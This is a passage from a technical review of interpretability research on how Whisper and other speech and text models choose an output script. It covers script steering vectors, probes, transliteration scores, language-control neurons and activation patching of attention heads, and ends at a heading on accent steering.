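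Whisper medium is the exception, scoring 0.91 in Cyrillic with prompting and 0.84 with steering. It scores 0.93 in Latin, so poor recognition does not explain the shortfall. Without a prompt, medium scores 0.63 in Latin and 0.44 in Cyrillic, so Cyrillic is its less frequent script too. Shim and colleagues' remark that steering sometimes does worse than prompting for a language's more frequent script therefore does not apply here.

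For Mandarin in Traditional characters, the two methods mostly tie:

| Whisper version | No prompt | Prompt | Steering, ten clips | Steering, one clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tiny | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| base | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| small | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| medium | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| large-v2 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| large-v3 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

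The scores without a prompt are much higher than those for Cyrillic, largely because Simplified and Traditional Chinese share characters. The two Chinese prompts would score 0.71 against each other, so a model that wrote only Simplified characters could still score around 0.7 on Traditional. The useful range is therefore narrow, and a difference of 0.10 matters more than for Serbian. For large-v3, which scores 0.93 on Simplified, prompting closes half of the gap between 0.65 and 0.93, and steering closes about 86%.

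For the scripts Whisper already tends to write, Latin for Serbian and Simplified for Mandarin, prompting and steering differ by at most 0.01 in every model.

The comparison is slightly biased toward steering because Shim and colleagues tuned the steering strength on validation clips but tried only one prompt per script. A longer or differently worded prompt might have worked better. In Rahman's benchmark, Gemma 4 E2B, a Google model that follows written instructions about audio, wrote Urdu mostly in Devanagari when asked only to transcribe the speech in its original language. Also naming the language and script in the instruction raised the share of characters in the correct script from 6.5% to 97.0%. Whisper's prompts work differently, because Whisper treats them as earlier text to continue and not as instructions. A fair test would still tune both methods on the same clips.

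### Vectors from a single clip

The vectors from one clip do almost as well as those from ten. The largest loss is 0.04, for Whisper tiny in Cyrillic, and no other loss exceeds 0.02.

By contrast, a voicing vector from one pair of phones had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the vector from all phones. A script vector is easier to estimate for two reasons. A transcript contains many tokens, so even one clip supplies an average over many activations. The two transcripts also come from the same recording, so the speaker, background noise and intended words are the same on both sides of the subtraction and largely cancel. These are not matched when [b] comes from one recording and [p] from another.

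The method uses more data than the phrase "one example" suggests. Shim and colleagues took the first clip that passed their filter, and finding it may require searching through many clips when a small model rarely obeys the prompt. They also needed validation clips to choose the strength. They report only one choice of clip for each setting, and repeating the test with many others would show whether the result depends on a lucky choice.

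### What the probe reads in the first layer

Steering tests only the "intervention" sense of linearity. For the "measurement" sense, Shim and colleagues used the script vectors of Whisper large-v2 as probes. For each language they collected 50 activations per script from the training clips and another 50 per script from the test clips. They subtracted the training average $\mu_\ell$ from each test activation, took its dot product with the script vector and converted the result to a probability:

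$$P(\text{Cyrillic}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-v_\ell \cdot (x - \mu_\ell)}}.$$

A positive dot product thus counts as Cyrillic and a negative one as Latin. This test used a stricter edit-distance limit of 0.1, which removes Chinese transcripts in the wrong script that the looser limit could admit. The probe separated the two scripts in every decoder layer, for both Serbian and Mandarin.

The first layer's activations already predict the script, so Shim and colleagues suggest that a system could run the probe there and decide whether to prompt or steer before computing the remaining layers. This early predictability would suggest that Whisper selects a script before it generates text.

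The probe could be separating the scripts by recognising the decoder's input, a simpler explanation that the paper does not discuss. Partway through a Cyrillic transcript, the first layer of Whisper's decoder receives the Cyrillic tokens already written, and different tokens enter as different vectors. The prompts also differ, and the first layer can draw on them too. The probe could therefore succeed even if the first layer computed nothing about the script to come, so probing these activations can't show whether they represent the upcoming script or only the input.

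Averaging activations over many tokens makes the scripts even easier to separate. Suppose the two scripts' averages are 1 apart along the script vector, and single tokens vary around them with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold halfway between the averages would misclassify about 31% of single tokens. If each activation is the average of 25 independent tokens, the standard deviation falls to 0.2 and the error to about 0.6%. A direction can therefore separate whole transcripts almost perfectly even if it only weakly predicts the script of a single token.

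A better test of planning would use no prompt and read the activation at the last special token, before Whisper has written any text. The decoder's input would then be the same for every Serbian clip, so any difference between activations would have to come from the audio. Whisper large-v2 would suit this test because it writes some Serbian in each script without a prompt. It would be evidence of an early decision if a probe on the model's first layer could predict which script Whisper would use for a clip. The system Shim and colleagues propose would need such a probe because it has to act before the transcript exists.

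The steering results still hold under the simpler explanation, but it suggests another way to understand them. If the vector partly represents that the preceding text is in Cyrillic, adding it could make Whisper continue as though it had already written Cyrillic. Steering would then act like a prompt whose strength the user can adjust. This fits the way Shim and colleagues made the vectors, and it would explain why steering works in small models where a real prompt has too little effect. Whisper would still use the direction, but to continue in a script rather than to choose one.

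### Script labels during training

Developers who train their own recogniser can build in a script setting. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025) describes a family of recognisers for more than 1,600 languages, some of which accept a label that specifies both language and script. Urdu was one motivation, because people write it in more than one script and early models could not determine which one the user wanted.

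Each combination of language and script in the training data has its own learned vector, which the decoder receives before the text. During training, the developers randomly replaced some labels with an "unknown" label so that the model would work with or without labels. Labelling half of the training samples was enough. When given labels, the model was considerably more accurate than one trained without them, mostly on recordings that would otherwise have been transcribed in the wrong language or script. When given no labels, it was almost as accurate as that model. The comparison doesn't separate script errors from language errors, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from correcting the script alone.

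A script label is easier to use than a script vector because users don't have to collect activations or tune the vector's strength. But as Shim and colleagues point out, Whisper has no script labels and might need retraining to add them. Labels also cover only the combinations of language and script that occur in the training data. A model could have labels for Serbian in Cyrillic and Italian in Latin letters, but none for Italian in Cyrillic. A script vector is separate from the language token, so users can try it on a language other than the one it came from. Shim and colleagues did this with some success.

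Good training data can also prevent many script errors without any labels. The *Omnilingual ASR* family includes simpler models that take no language or script input. In Rahman's stricter Pashto test, one of these produced recognisably Pashto script in 93.8% of its transcripts, while no version of Whisper exceeded 0.8%. Steering may be of limited use when Whisper so rarely uses the right script, because the method needs at least one clip that Whisper transcribes well in the target script. No experiment has yet compared script labels and script vectors in the same model.

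## Writing a language in a script it does not normally use

Whisper's training data included Serbian in both Cyrillic and Latin script. Shim and colleagues also tried languages in scripts that their speakers rarely or never use, such as Korean in Latin letters and Italian in Cyrillic. Transliteration means rewriting a language in another script, and romanisation is transliteration into Latin letters.

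Writing a language in a script it does not normally use is a stronger test of a script direction than switching Serbian between Cyrillic and Latin. A vector computed from Serbian could contain anything that distinguishes Serbian Cyrillic text from Serbian Latin text, including particular words. Little of that would help Whisper write Korean in Latin letters, so if the vector still changes the script, it must contain something more general.

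### A vector borrowed from Serbian

Prompting Whisper large-v2 produced almost no successful transcripts to average into a Hindi or Korean vector. The prompt *yah ek hindi vaakya hai* ("this is a Hindi sentence") raised the model's score for romanised Hindi only from 0.01 to 0.02. For Greek, Japanese, Korean and Russian, prompts left the score unchanged at 0.01 or 0.02. Shim and colleagues therefore used the Latin vector from Serbian, and the Cyrillic vector presumably came from Serbian too.

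The scoring is the same as for Serbian and ignores text outside the target script, so a perfect Hindi transcript in Devanagari scores about 0. The reference transcripts came from rule-based transliteration tools.

| Language | Latin, Serbian vector | Latin, recomputed vector | Cyrillic, Serbian vector | Cyrillic, recomputed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Russian | 0.67 | 0.73 | – | – |
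| Greek | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Japanese | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Korean | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Italian | – | – | 0.43 | 0.15 |

The Serbian vector romanised Hindi and Russian well, Greek fairly well, and Japanese and Korean poorly. Recognition accuracy does not explain this order. Radford and colleagues report a higher word error rate for large-v2 on Hindi (21.5%) than on Korean (14.3%), but the romanisation score for Hindi is more than three times the score for Korean.

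With the vector, Whisper's spelling was only partly Serbian. In Shim and colleagues' Russian example, it wrote *brejka* with a *j*, as Serbian would, but *takzhe* with an English-style *zh*, where Serbian has *ž*. The Italian output in Cyrillic contains the Russian letter э, which Serbian does not use.

### Recomputing the vector from steered output

Shim and colleagues then used the steered transcripts as examples for a new vector. For Korean, they ran Whisper with the Serbian vector, kept ten clips whose transcripts were close enough to the references, and repeated the difference of means on the new activations. They call this the pseudo-label method because the model's own output replaces human transcripts. The filter still needs correct transcripts and a transliteration tool.

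All five romanisation scores rose, and the Japanese and Korean scores more than doubled. The recomputed vectors also worked at lower strengths, 0.2 for Japanese and 0.1 for the other languages, whereas the Serbian vector had needed 0.2 or 0.3.

The success of the Serbian vector supports Shim and colleagues' claim that the romanisation direction is similar across languages. They also cite the improvement from recomputing it with Korean data as evidence, but that improvement suggests that the Korean and Serbian directions differ. If they were the same, recomputing should have changed little.

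The paper does not report the cosine between the old and new vectors, which would measure their similarity directly. Even a high cosine would be ambiguous, because the steered activations already contain the Serbian vector. A cleaner comparison would feed the finished romanised transcripts into Whisper without steering and compute the new vector from those activations.

### Why Cyrillic is harder

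Only Italian reached a moderate score in Cyrillic, 0.43, and recomputing the vector cut that to 0.15. Shim and colleagues suggest that Italian did best because its usual script is Latin, the script of most of Whisper's training data. They see the general success of romanisation as support for this.

Latin letters dominate Whisper's training data. Of its 680,000 hours of audio, 83% are paired with English text. That includes 125,000 hours of speech in other languages with English translations, so in training Whisper often produced Latin letters from non-English speech, although it was translating that speech into English.

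Whisper may also have been trained on romanised transcripts. Radford and colleagues kept a recording as a transcription example only if software detected the same language in the speech and the text. A romanised Hindi transcript would have met this condition if the software classified it as Hindi, but would have been included as a translation if the software wrongly classified it as English.

Smaller versions of Whisper romanise Hindi without steering. Rahman found that tiny and base wrote mostly Latin letters for 82% of Hindi clips, often as plausible phonetic spellings, while 96% of the characters large-v2 wrote were Devanagari. The Serbian vector may therefore bring out a behaviour that large-v2 normally suppresses. If so, romanised Hindi is weaker evidence of a new ability than Italian written in Cyrillic.

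Italian's lead may come from how the Cyrillic vector is built, as well as from the amount of Latin text. The vector is the Cyrillic average minus the Latin average, so adding it to Italian both promotes Cyrillic and suppresses Italian's usual script. Adding it to Hindi also promotes Cyrillic, but it suppresses Latin, which Whisper would not have written anyway.

As an invented example, suppose the decoder scores each script and writes in the one with the highest score. For Hindi, the scores are 5 for Devanagari, 3 for Latin and 0 for Cyrillic. For Italian, they are 5 for Latin and 0 for Cyrillic. The Cyrillic vector adds $s$ to the Cyrillic score and subtracts $s$ from the Latin score, and the Latin vector does the opposite.

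- Hindi switches to Latin when $3 + s > 5$, so $s$ must exceed 2.
- Hindi switches to Cyrillic when $s > 5$.
- Italian switches to Cyrillic when $s > 5 - s$, so $s$ must exceed 2.5.

Both explanations apply here. Latin's high starting score makes Hindi easy to romanise, and the subtraction makes Italian easier than Hindi to write in Cyrillic. The romanisation results partly fit the subtraction explanation. Recomputing the vector to subtract the language's own script instead of Cyrillic produced a large gain for Japanese and Korean but a small one for Russian, whose own script is Cyrillic. Hindi gained only 0.02, which the subtraction alone does not explain.

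Many of the Cyrillic outputs mix scripts. One Korean transcript stays in Korean letters for about half the sentence, then switches to Cyrillic. Averaging activations over such a transcript blends the two scripts, which would spoil a recomputed vector. Shim and colleagues also had to relax their filter from an edit distance of 0.4 to 0.8 for Cyrillic, so a transcript with a similarity just above 0.2 could serve as an example. They suggest that one good transcript might produce a better vector than ten noisy ones.

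### Spelling by sound

A rule-based tool works only from the spelling, whereas Whisper also has the recording. For the Korean phrase 갖추고 있다 ("is equipped with"), the tool writes *gajcugo issda*, but speakers say something closer to *katchugoitta*. The letters that the tool writes as *j* and *ss* normally stand for sounds like those in *jar* and *see*, but Koreans pronounce both as [t] at the end of a syllable. Whisper's steered output was *gachugo itda*, which has a *t* in the second word and no *j* in the first.

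Greek gives a more regular example. Several vowels that once sounded different have merged into [i], but Greeks still spell them differently. The steered output has *i* for all of them:

| Greek word | Letters pronounced [i] | Rule-based tool | Whisper with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| σκεφτείτε | ει | skefteite | skeftite |
| διαδρομή | ι, η | diadrome | diadromi |
| όμοια | οι | omoia | omia |
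| κάλυψη | υ, η | kalypse | kalipsi |

In Japanese, the character は usually stands for *ha*, but speakers say *wa* when it marks the topic of a sentence. The tool wrote *ha* and Whisper wrote *wa*.

These outputs match the pronunciation, but Whisper could have learned some of them as spellings. South Korea's official romanisation of the phrase is *gatchugo itda*, standard romanised Japanese uses *wa* for the topic marker, and Greeks who type in Latin letters often write *i* for all these vowels. The possessive particle 의 in the Korean sentence is harder to explain this way, because Whisper wrote it as *e*, which is how Koreans usually say it, whereas the official spelling is *ui*.

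The Russian output also looks like phonetic spelling. Whisper wrote это ("this") as *eta* rather than the usual *eto*, and the unstressed final vowel sounds closer to [a]. But *eta* is also the feminine form of the same word and sounds identical, so the output may be the wrong form rather than a phonetic spelling.

### What the scores miss

The references follow spelling, so Whisper scores lower when it writes words as they sound. With spaces removed, *gachugoitda* is four edits from the 12-letter reference *gajcugoissda*, so it scores 0.67. The whole Greek sentence that contains the words above is eight edits from its 63-letter reference, ignoring capitals, and scores 0.87. Greek's average of 0.73 may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it looks.

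The Cyrillic references have the same problem, as in the earlier example of Italian *specifico*. When the Cyrillic tool did not support a language, Shim and colleagues romanised the text and then converted it to Cyrillic, which can combine the errors of two tools. The penalty depends on how much a language's spelling differs from its pronunciation, so small differences between languages in the table mean little, but no such penalty could explain a score of 0.05.

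The filter for the recomputed vectors also uses these references, so it favours transcripts that resemble the spelling over equally good ones that follow the sound.

For transliteration, Shim and colleagues chose the steering strength that produced the single best clip, because scores varied so much between clips. For Serbian and Mandarin, they had chosen the strength with the highest average score on the validation clips. Suppose one strength scores 0.9 on one clip and 0.1 on nine others, while another scores 0.6 on all ten. Under the transliteration rule, they would choose the first, although its average is only 0.18.

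The reported scores are averages over separate test clips, so this rule is more likely to understate the vectors' effectiveness than to exaggerate it. The rule also makes comparisons between the Serbian and recomputed vectors less reliable, since one clip that scored well by chance could determine the strength for either. Italian's drop from 0.43 to 0.15 could be partly due to a poor choice of strength. For Japanese and Korean in Cyrillic, the rule gave a strength of 0.5 for the recomputed vector, the highest tried, so the best value may be higher.

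### Names and loanwords

Some words appeared in their English spelling, rather than following the local pronunciation or letters. The romanised Japanese output has *Hong Kong* and *victoria harbour*, where the tool gives *honkon* and *bikutoria haabaa*. The Korean output has *Internet* and *communication*, both loanwords from English. The correctly spelled *communication* scores only 0.44 against the tool's *keomyunikeisyeon*.

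Names were also the easiest parts of a transcript to steer and often changed script at strengths too low to affect the rest. In one Greek sentence steered towards Cyrillic, only the Indian names and terms changed script. Shim and colleagues suggest that Whisper has stronger links between the spellings of such words in different scripts because the words sound similar in many languages. The large share of English in the training data would then favour the English spelling.

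The decoder did not always use English spelling. In the same Japanese sentence, it wrote *biru* for "building" and *bougurafu* for "bar graph", which both have parts borrowed from English but are spelled as Japanese speakers say them. The decoder therefore seems to retrieve the spelling of a known word in some cases and build a spelling from smaller pieces that match the sound in others.

### Sound without audio

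The smaller pieces could come from Whisper's decoder rather than the recording, because the decoder is a language model, and language models can learn a good deal about pronunciation from text. McLaughlin, Khurana and Merullo (2025), in *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme*, looked for this knowledge in Llama 3.2 1B, a text-only model from Meta. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English speech sounds a word contains from the word's embedding, the vector that represents a token before the first layer.

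The probe was right for about 96% of words, compared with 42% when random vectors replaced the embeddings. Random vectors contain no information about pronunciation, so a probe could hardly name all the sounds in 42% of words it had not seen. The scores therefore probably include words from the probe's training data or give credit for partly correct answers. The gap is still evidence that the embeddings contain information about sound, but 96% may overstate how well the probe works on new words.

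McLaughlin and colleagues also changed the embeddings and asked Llama for rhymes. The probe has one set of weights for each speech sound, and they used these weights as vectors. If $\xi$ is the vector for a word's vowel and $\mu$ the vector for another vowel, the edited embedding is

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi),$$

where $c$ is the steering strength. They started from *leet*, which has the vowel of *see*, and moved it towards the vowel of *bed*. As $c$ increased, Llama's suggested rhymes switched from the first vowel to the second. Probe weights need not work as steering vectors, but here they did.

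The switch sometimes produced a third vowel. When McLaughlin and colleagues moved *store* towards the vowel of *bed*, small strengths produced words with the vowel of *see*. The same happened with other words that have the vowel of *store*. The researchers interpret this as a sign that Llama's vowels have a consistent arrangement. It also means that the vector does not control one vowel independently of the others.

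An attention head in Llama links sounds across scripts. Attention heads copy information from one token's position to another, and McLaughlin and colleagues found one that copies information from the word to be rhymed to the place where Llama writes the rhyme. For *plush*, the tokens that the head's output made more likely included an Arabic token pronounced *sh*, and for *clean*, they included a Hindi token pronounced *een*. A model can therefore learn from text alone that tokens in different scripts sound alike. Whisper would need this kind of link to write Korean in Latin letters.

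The evidence for the head's role in rhyming is limited. McLaughlin and colleagues inspected 100 runs by hand. Llama suggested a correct rhyme in 55 of them, and in all 55 the head's output favoured tokens with similar sounds. In another 25 runs, the head's output also favoured such tokens, but Llama did not suggest a correct rhyme.

Spelling could explain part of these results, since words that sound alike often share letters. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, separated spelling from sound using the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on sound. They trained a linear probe on the embeddings of words whose first letter and first sound agree, such as *banana* and *apple*, and tested it on exceptions such as *hour* and *university*. The probe correctly classified all 41 exceptions in a 3-billion-parameter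 Llama 3.2, and 39 of 41 and 49 of 50 in two other models.

Kim and Lee also invented tokens whose embeddings differed only along the probe's direction. Moving a token along this direction switched the models' preference between *a* and *an*, so the models use the direction when they write. But moving the token had only weak and inconsistent effects when the researchers asked the models directly whether the word began with a vowel sound. The probe's labels came from how words are used with *a* and *an* in Wikipedia, not from recordings or a pronunciation dictionary. The direction might therefore represent which article a word takes rather than its first sound.

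Other text models encode less information about pronunciation than the 96% suggests. Liao and Shi (2026), in *How Tokenization Limits Phonological Knowledge Representation in Language Models*, tested whether linear probes could recognise rhymes between words whose last three letters differ. In two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes on the best layers were about 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Splitting the words into single letters raised this to about 85%, so the usual tokens seem to obscure some information about sound.

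Whisper's phonetic spellings could draw on similar links that its decoder may have learned from transcripts, or on the encoder's representation of the audio. To distinguish these sources, researchers could record invented words, which have no learned spelling, and check whether the steered output matches the recorded sounds. They could also record the same Korean sentence with the possessive particle pronounced once as *e* and once as *ui*. If the romanisation changed with the pronunciation, the decoder would be using the recorded sound.

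## The components and decoding steps that set the script

Adding a script vector can switch Whisper's output from Latin to Cyrillic, but this doesn't show which part of the decoder normally sets the script. Shim and colleagues add the vector in every decoder layer at once, so their results could look much the same whether one layer or all of them caused the switch. Finding the responsible parts requires changing small pieces of a model separately and checking how the output changes. Two 2026 studies do this, one with models that accept speech and the other with text-only models.

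### Neurons that control the output language

Nakai, Suresh and Demberg (2026), in *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech–Text Models*, looked for neurons that control which language a model writes. A neuron here is one entry in a vector that the model computes. They mainly studied SeamlessM4T v2, Meta's translation model, which accepts speech or text and uses one text decoder for both. They synthesised 1,000 spoken sentences in each of five languages with a single voice, so differences between speakers could not affect the result. To push the output from German to Japanese, they used the following method.

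1. Let the model transcribe the recordings up to a chosen decoding step, such as the sixth token. Average each neuron's value over the tokens up to that step.
2. Rank the recordings by each neuron's average. Keep the 1,000 neurons that most reliably put Japanese recordings at the top and the 1,000 that most reliably put them at the bottom. Nakai and colleagues call these language-control neurons.
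3. While the model transcribes German speech, fix these neurons at their median values for Japanese. Count the share of output tokens in Chinese or Japanese characters.

The table lists the steps at which Nakai and colleagues selected the neurons. The percentages are the share of all output tokens in the target script.

| Speech → target language | Step 1 | Step 3 | Step 6 | Step 9 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
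| German → Japanese | 0.00 | 3.29 | 60.85 | 79.40 | 83.32 |
| German → Chinese | 0.00 | 34.26 | 74.96 | 85.98 | 85.81 |
| Japanese → German | 0.10 | 52.19 | 89.28 | 94.87 | 95.43 |
| Japanese → French | 0.10 | 4.45 | 33.64 | 42.39 | 43.78 |

Fixing randomly chosen neurons from the same parts of the model at their Japanese medians had no effect on German speech (0.00%), and neither did fixing neurons from the middle of the ranking. These controls show that it matters which neurons are fixed, but they are less informative about whether the size of the disturbance matters. A neuron that behaves similarly in German and Japanese has similar medians for both, so fixing it at its Japanese median changes little.

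The zeros at step 1 mean that activity at that step is a poor guide to which neurons control the choice of language. They do not mean that SeamlessM4T makes the choice later, since its first word is already in German. At step 1 the decoder has written almost nothing, so a neuron can score well just by responding to the sound of Japanese. By step 11 the averages include the decoder's own Japanese text, which favours neurons involved in writing it. Averaging over eleven tokens also reduces noise.

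But the later neurons might mainly reflect the language of the text so far. If so, fixing them at the values they take for Japanese would make the decoder continue as though it had already written Japanese, much as a script vector may act like a prompt in Whisper.

Neurons selected from speech also worked when SeamlessM4T repeated a written sentence, though less well. At step 11, the average rate was 40% for text and 81% for speech, so the decoder seems to use some of the same language control for both.

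The pattern did not carry over to Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which feeds audio into a large language model. For German speech pushed to Japanese, the rate was 17% with neurons from step 1 and 0.07% with neurons from steps 6 and 11. When the model repeated Japanese text, random neurons produced 42–47% Latin script, more than the neurons selected for German. In a separate analysis of neurons that respond to the input language, 45–47% were shared between speech and text in Qwen2-Audio, compared with 5–7% in SeamlessM4T. Neurons that respond to a language in both speech and text therefore do not necessarily control the output in both.

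*CRANE* (2026), a study of text models, avoids this problem by assigning a set of neurons to a language only if disturbing them harms the model's performance in that language more than in others.

### A new language or only a new script?

German and Japanese differ in language as well as script, and counting characters cannot distinguish a translation into Japanese from German words spelled in Japanese characters. Nakai and colleagues therefore also ran fastText, a program that estimates the language of a text. For German pushed to Japanese at step 11, fastText gave Japanese an average probability of 71%, not far below the script rate of 83%. For Japanese pushed to French, it gave French only 14%, although 44% of the tokens were in Latin script.

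They also read 100 outputs from tests between German and Chinese, ten for each condition. With speech and neurons from step 11, 84% of the tokens were in the target language and matched the meaning of the original. But five of the ten outputs collapsed into repetition. Four of the other five kept the meaning of the sentence. In one example, the decoder replaced German words with Chinese ones but left the verb 听 ("hear") at the end, where German puts *hören*.

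The intervention therefore changes the script by changing the words, whereas a Serbian script vector changes the script but keeps the same words. SeamlessM4T may have separate neurons for script, but this experiment could not find them because none of its five languages appeared in two scripts.

### Latin letters in the middle layers

Text-only models offer more direct evidence about script. In *RomanLens*, Saji, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied them with the logit lens, which applies the model's final token-scoring step to an activation from a middle layer. The result approximates what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. When Llama 2 translated the French word for "door" into Hindi, the scores at layers 20 to 29 intermittently favoured pieces of the romanised word *darwaza* before the model settled on Devanagari. Saji and colleagues call this latent romanisation.

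In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern when text models rewrote Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic and Greek letters. They propose that the models use Latin script as a common intermediate form from which they produce other scripts.

Saji and colleagues' measure is lenient because it counts a layer as romanised if any matching Latin token has a probability above 0.1, and in the middle of a word, any part of the romanised form counts as a match, even one letter. Counting matches with an unrelated word would show how many arise by chance. Gurgurov and colleagues treat the logit lens as evidence of what can be decoded from a layer's activations, not of what the model relies on.

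Gurgurov and colleagues also trained probes to tell native script from Latin, using activations averaged over whole sentences in Hindi and Arabic. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was near chance in the early layers and almost perfect in the late ones, whereas Whisper's scripts were separable in every decoder layer. The low early accuracy is surprising because Devanagari and romanised Hindi consist of different tokens, so a good probe should separate them in the first layer. In two Aya Expanse models, accuracy was high in most layers. Gurgurov and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, but the difference in tokens would explain it too. Two other measures also show the scripts moving apart in Llama's later layers, so the separation probably does grow, but the near-chance scores may be due more to the probe than to the early layers.

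Gurgurov and colleagues computed their steering vectors as differences of means, scaled them to length 1 and added them in every layer. At a strength of 0.25, the vectors switched the script of most answers in both directions. They then averaged the Hindi and Arabic vectors and tested the average on other languages. It switched most of the scripts they tested to Latin, including Cyrillic, Greek, Thai and Chinese characters. Steering away from Latin changed outputs only occasionally, and the resulting script varied, with Polish drifting towards Cyrillic, Indonesian towards Thai and French towards Arabic. The averaged vector thus seems to separate Latin from all other scripts. It is unlikely to specify one other script, since it averages the vectors for two.

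### Patching attention heads

Gurgurov and colleagues tested Llama's attention heads to find where the model sets the script. They used activation patching, which copies the output of one head from one run of the model into another.

1. Take a sentence in Devanagari and the same sentence in Latin letters.
2. Run the model on each version and save every head's output at the last token.
3. Run the Latin version again, but replace one head's output with the one saved from the Devanagari run.
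4. Measure how far this shifts the model's next token towards Devanagari.
5. Repeat for every head, for 50 sentence pairs and in the opposite direction. Rank the heads by the combined size of their effects in both directions.

The measure in step 4 is the change in the script margin,

$$m = \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{nat}}} e^{z_t} \;-\; \log \sum_{t \in V_{\text{lat}}} e^{z_t},$$

where $z_t$ is the model's score for token $t$, and $V_{\text{nat}}$ and $V_{\text{lat}}$ are the tokens that begin with a Devanagari or a Latin character. The margin is the logarithm of the odds of Devanagari against Latin, so raising it by 2 multiplies those odds by about 7.4.

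Gurgurov and colleagues patched five heads that stood out in layers 20 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B while the model answered 70 new prompts in romanised Hindi. Patching them at only the first token of the answer switched 36% of the answers to Devanagari, and patching them at every token switched all of the answers. Patching five random heads or the five lowest-ranked heads switched none.

The top three heads alone also switched almost nothing. Contributions that add up can produce this jump from nearly 0% to 100%, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token, so the five heads need not form a special unit. Suppose a prompt starts with a margin of −4 and each head adds 1. With three heads the margin is −1 and the model still picks Latin, but with five it is +1 and the script switches.

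These heads alone can change the script, but the model usually doesn't need them to write in a given script. When Gurgurov and colleagues set the ten strongest heads to zero on Devanagari prompts, only 20% of the answers changed to Latin.

The heads may contribute the script of the prompt. Without other instructions, the model normally answers in the script of the question, and heads are well suited to carrying that information forward. This would explain why patching one token often fails, because the prompt is still in Latin letters and the heads respond to it again from the second token on. Whisper has no written question to match unless a user supplies a prompt, so the same heads would not explain the script of its first word.

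Hindi and Arabic yielded largely the same heads. Patching these heads with activations from each language's own sentences also switched the script for most of five further languages (Russian, Marathi, Urdu, Greek and Japanese). In one Thai example, patching failed to produce Latin letters. In one Marathi example, it changed the language as well as the script. Asked in Marathi for a short story, the patched model began *Ek baar ek chhote sa gav mein*, which is Hindi. In the larger models, the ten strongest heads sometimes had weaker effects, perhaps because the effect is spread across more heads.

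### Two different asymmetries

Patching in the opposite direction, from Devanagari to Latin, gave weaker results. Patching the same five heads switched 4% of answers when done at the first token and 77% when done throughout. No single head stood out, and Gurgurov and colleagues plot these effects on a scale that ends at 0.3, compared with 2 for the other direction. They conclude that a compact group of heads produces non-Latin script, while Latin script is the model's default and comes from small contributions across the model.

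If Latin is the default script, it should be easy to steer towards, but it was the harder target for Hindi and Arabic. Gurgurov and colleagues argue that, for the heads, this is because patching removes the signal for Devanagari without adding one for Latin. Another possible explanation is that Devanagari is the usual script for Hindi, so a model given romanised Hindi may already favour it and need only a small change to produce it. Serbian could separate the two explanations, because both of its scripts are in common use.

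Shim and colleagues steered Whisper's transcriptions of Hindi, Greek, Japanese and Korean towards Latin and towards Cyrillic, and found Latin much easier to induce. Gurgurov and colleagues instead compared Latin with the language's own script. Their test on other languages is the closest parallel, as steering towards Latin generalised better than steering away from it. A large share of Latin text in training could favour Latin in both cases. But Whisper transcribes sound rather than answering written prompts, and Shim and colleagues did not look for the heads or neurons involved.

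Even in text models, there is evidence against a shared Latin form. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, identified neurons in Llama and Gemma models that respond selectively to particular languages. For most languages with a non-Latin script, fewer than 30% of the neurons selected for either the native or the romanised text were selected for both. Romanised text shared almost none with English. More overlap might be expected if models routed all scripts through Latin. But the selection excludes neurons that respond to many languages, and a shared route would probably use those neurons.

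Romanised text is also a rather artificial test. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) uses Serbian instead, because training data includes real Serbian text in both Latin and Cyrillic. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) adds that software can convert text between the two scripts without loss, so the meaning stays the same.

### What a test on Whisper would need

No published experiment appears to have traced script to particular parts of Whisper's decoder. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Beyond Transcription*, but they studied a different fault, in which Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase over and over. They patched parts of large-v3's decoder on 102 recordings prone to this. The effective patches were in cross-attention, through which the decoder draws on the audio. Patching cross-attention in layer 23 stopped the repetition in 76% of cases,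 and patching a single head in layer 18 had a similar effect. Patching self-attention, which draws on the text already written, had no measurable effect.

The decoder may instead get the script from its text input. A matching experiment would run Whisper large-v2 on the same Serbian recording with a Cyrillic prompt and with a Latin one, then swap the output of one head or layer at a time between the runs and measure the script margin. Because the audio is identical, the difference has to come from the text, so self-attention would be the first component to test. The two transcripts split into different numbers of tokens, so the experiment would have to compare them at matching word boundaries, such as after *Ovo je* and *Ово је*.

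Such a test would find the components that continue a script already in use. To find the components that choose the script, researchers would have to patch activations just before the first word, between recordings that Whisper writes in different scripts without a prompt. They would also need to convert both outputs to one script and check that the words had not changed, which was not possible in the SeamlessM4T experiment.

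Latent romanisation would be easier to look for. Glazer and colleagues have already applied the logit lens to Whisper's decoder in six languages, including Chinese. The probability of the final token stayed low until about layer 20 and then rose sharply. They did not report whether romanised Chinese appeared in the earlier layers.

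## Changing accent inside speech generators and audio language models

An accent combines many differences in sound. A Mandarin speaker of English may say *think* with an [s], change the length of some vowels and stress different syllables. Several studies from 2026 nevertheless try to capture a whole accent in one vector. They add or subtract the vector in a middle layer while the model runs, so its effect depends on how the later layers process it. Choi and colleagues edited voicing after WavLM's last layer, so they could not test how later layers would process the change.

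### Removing an accent from a cloned voice

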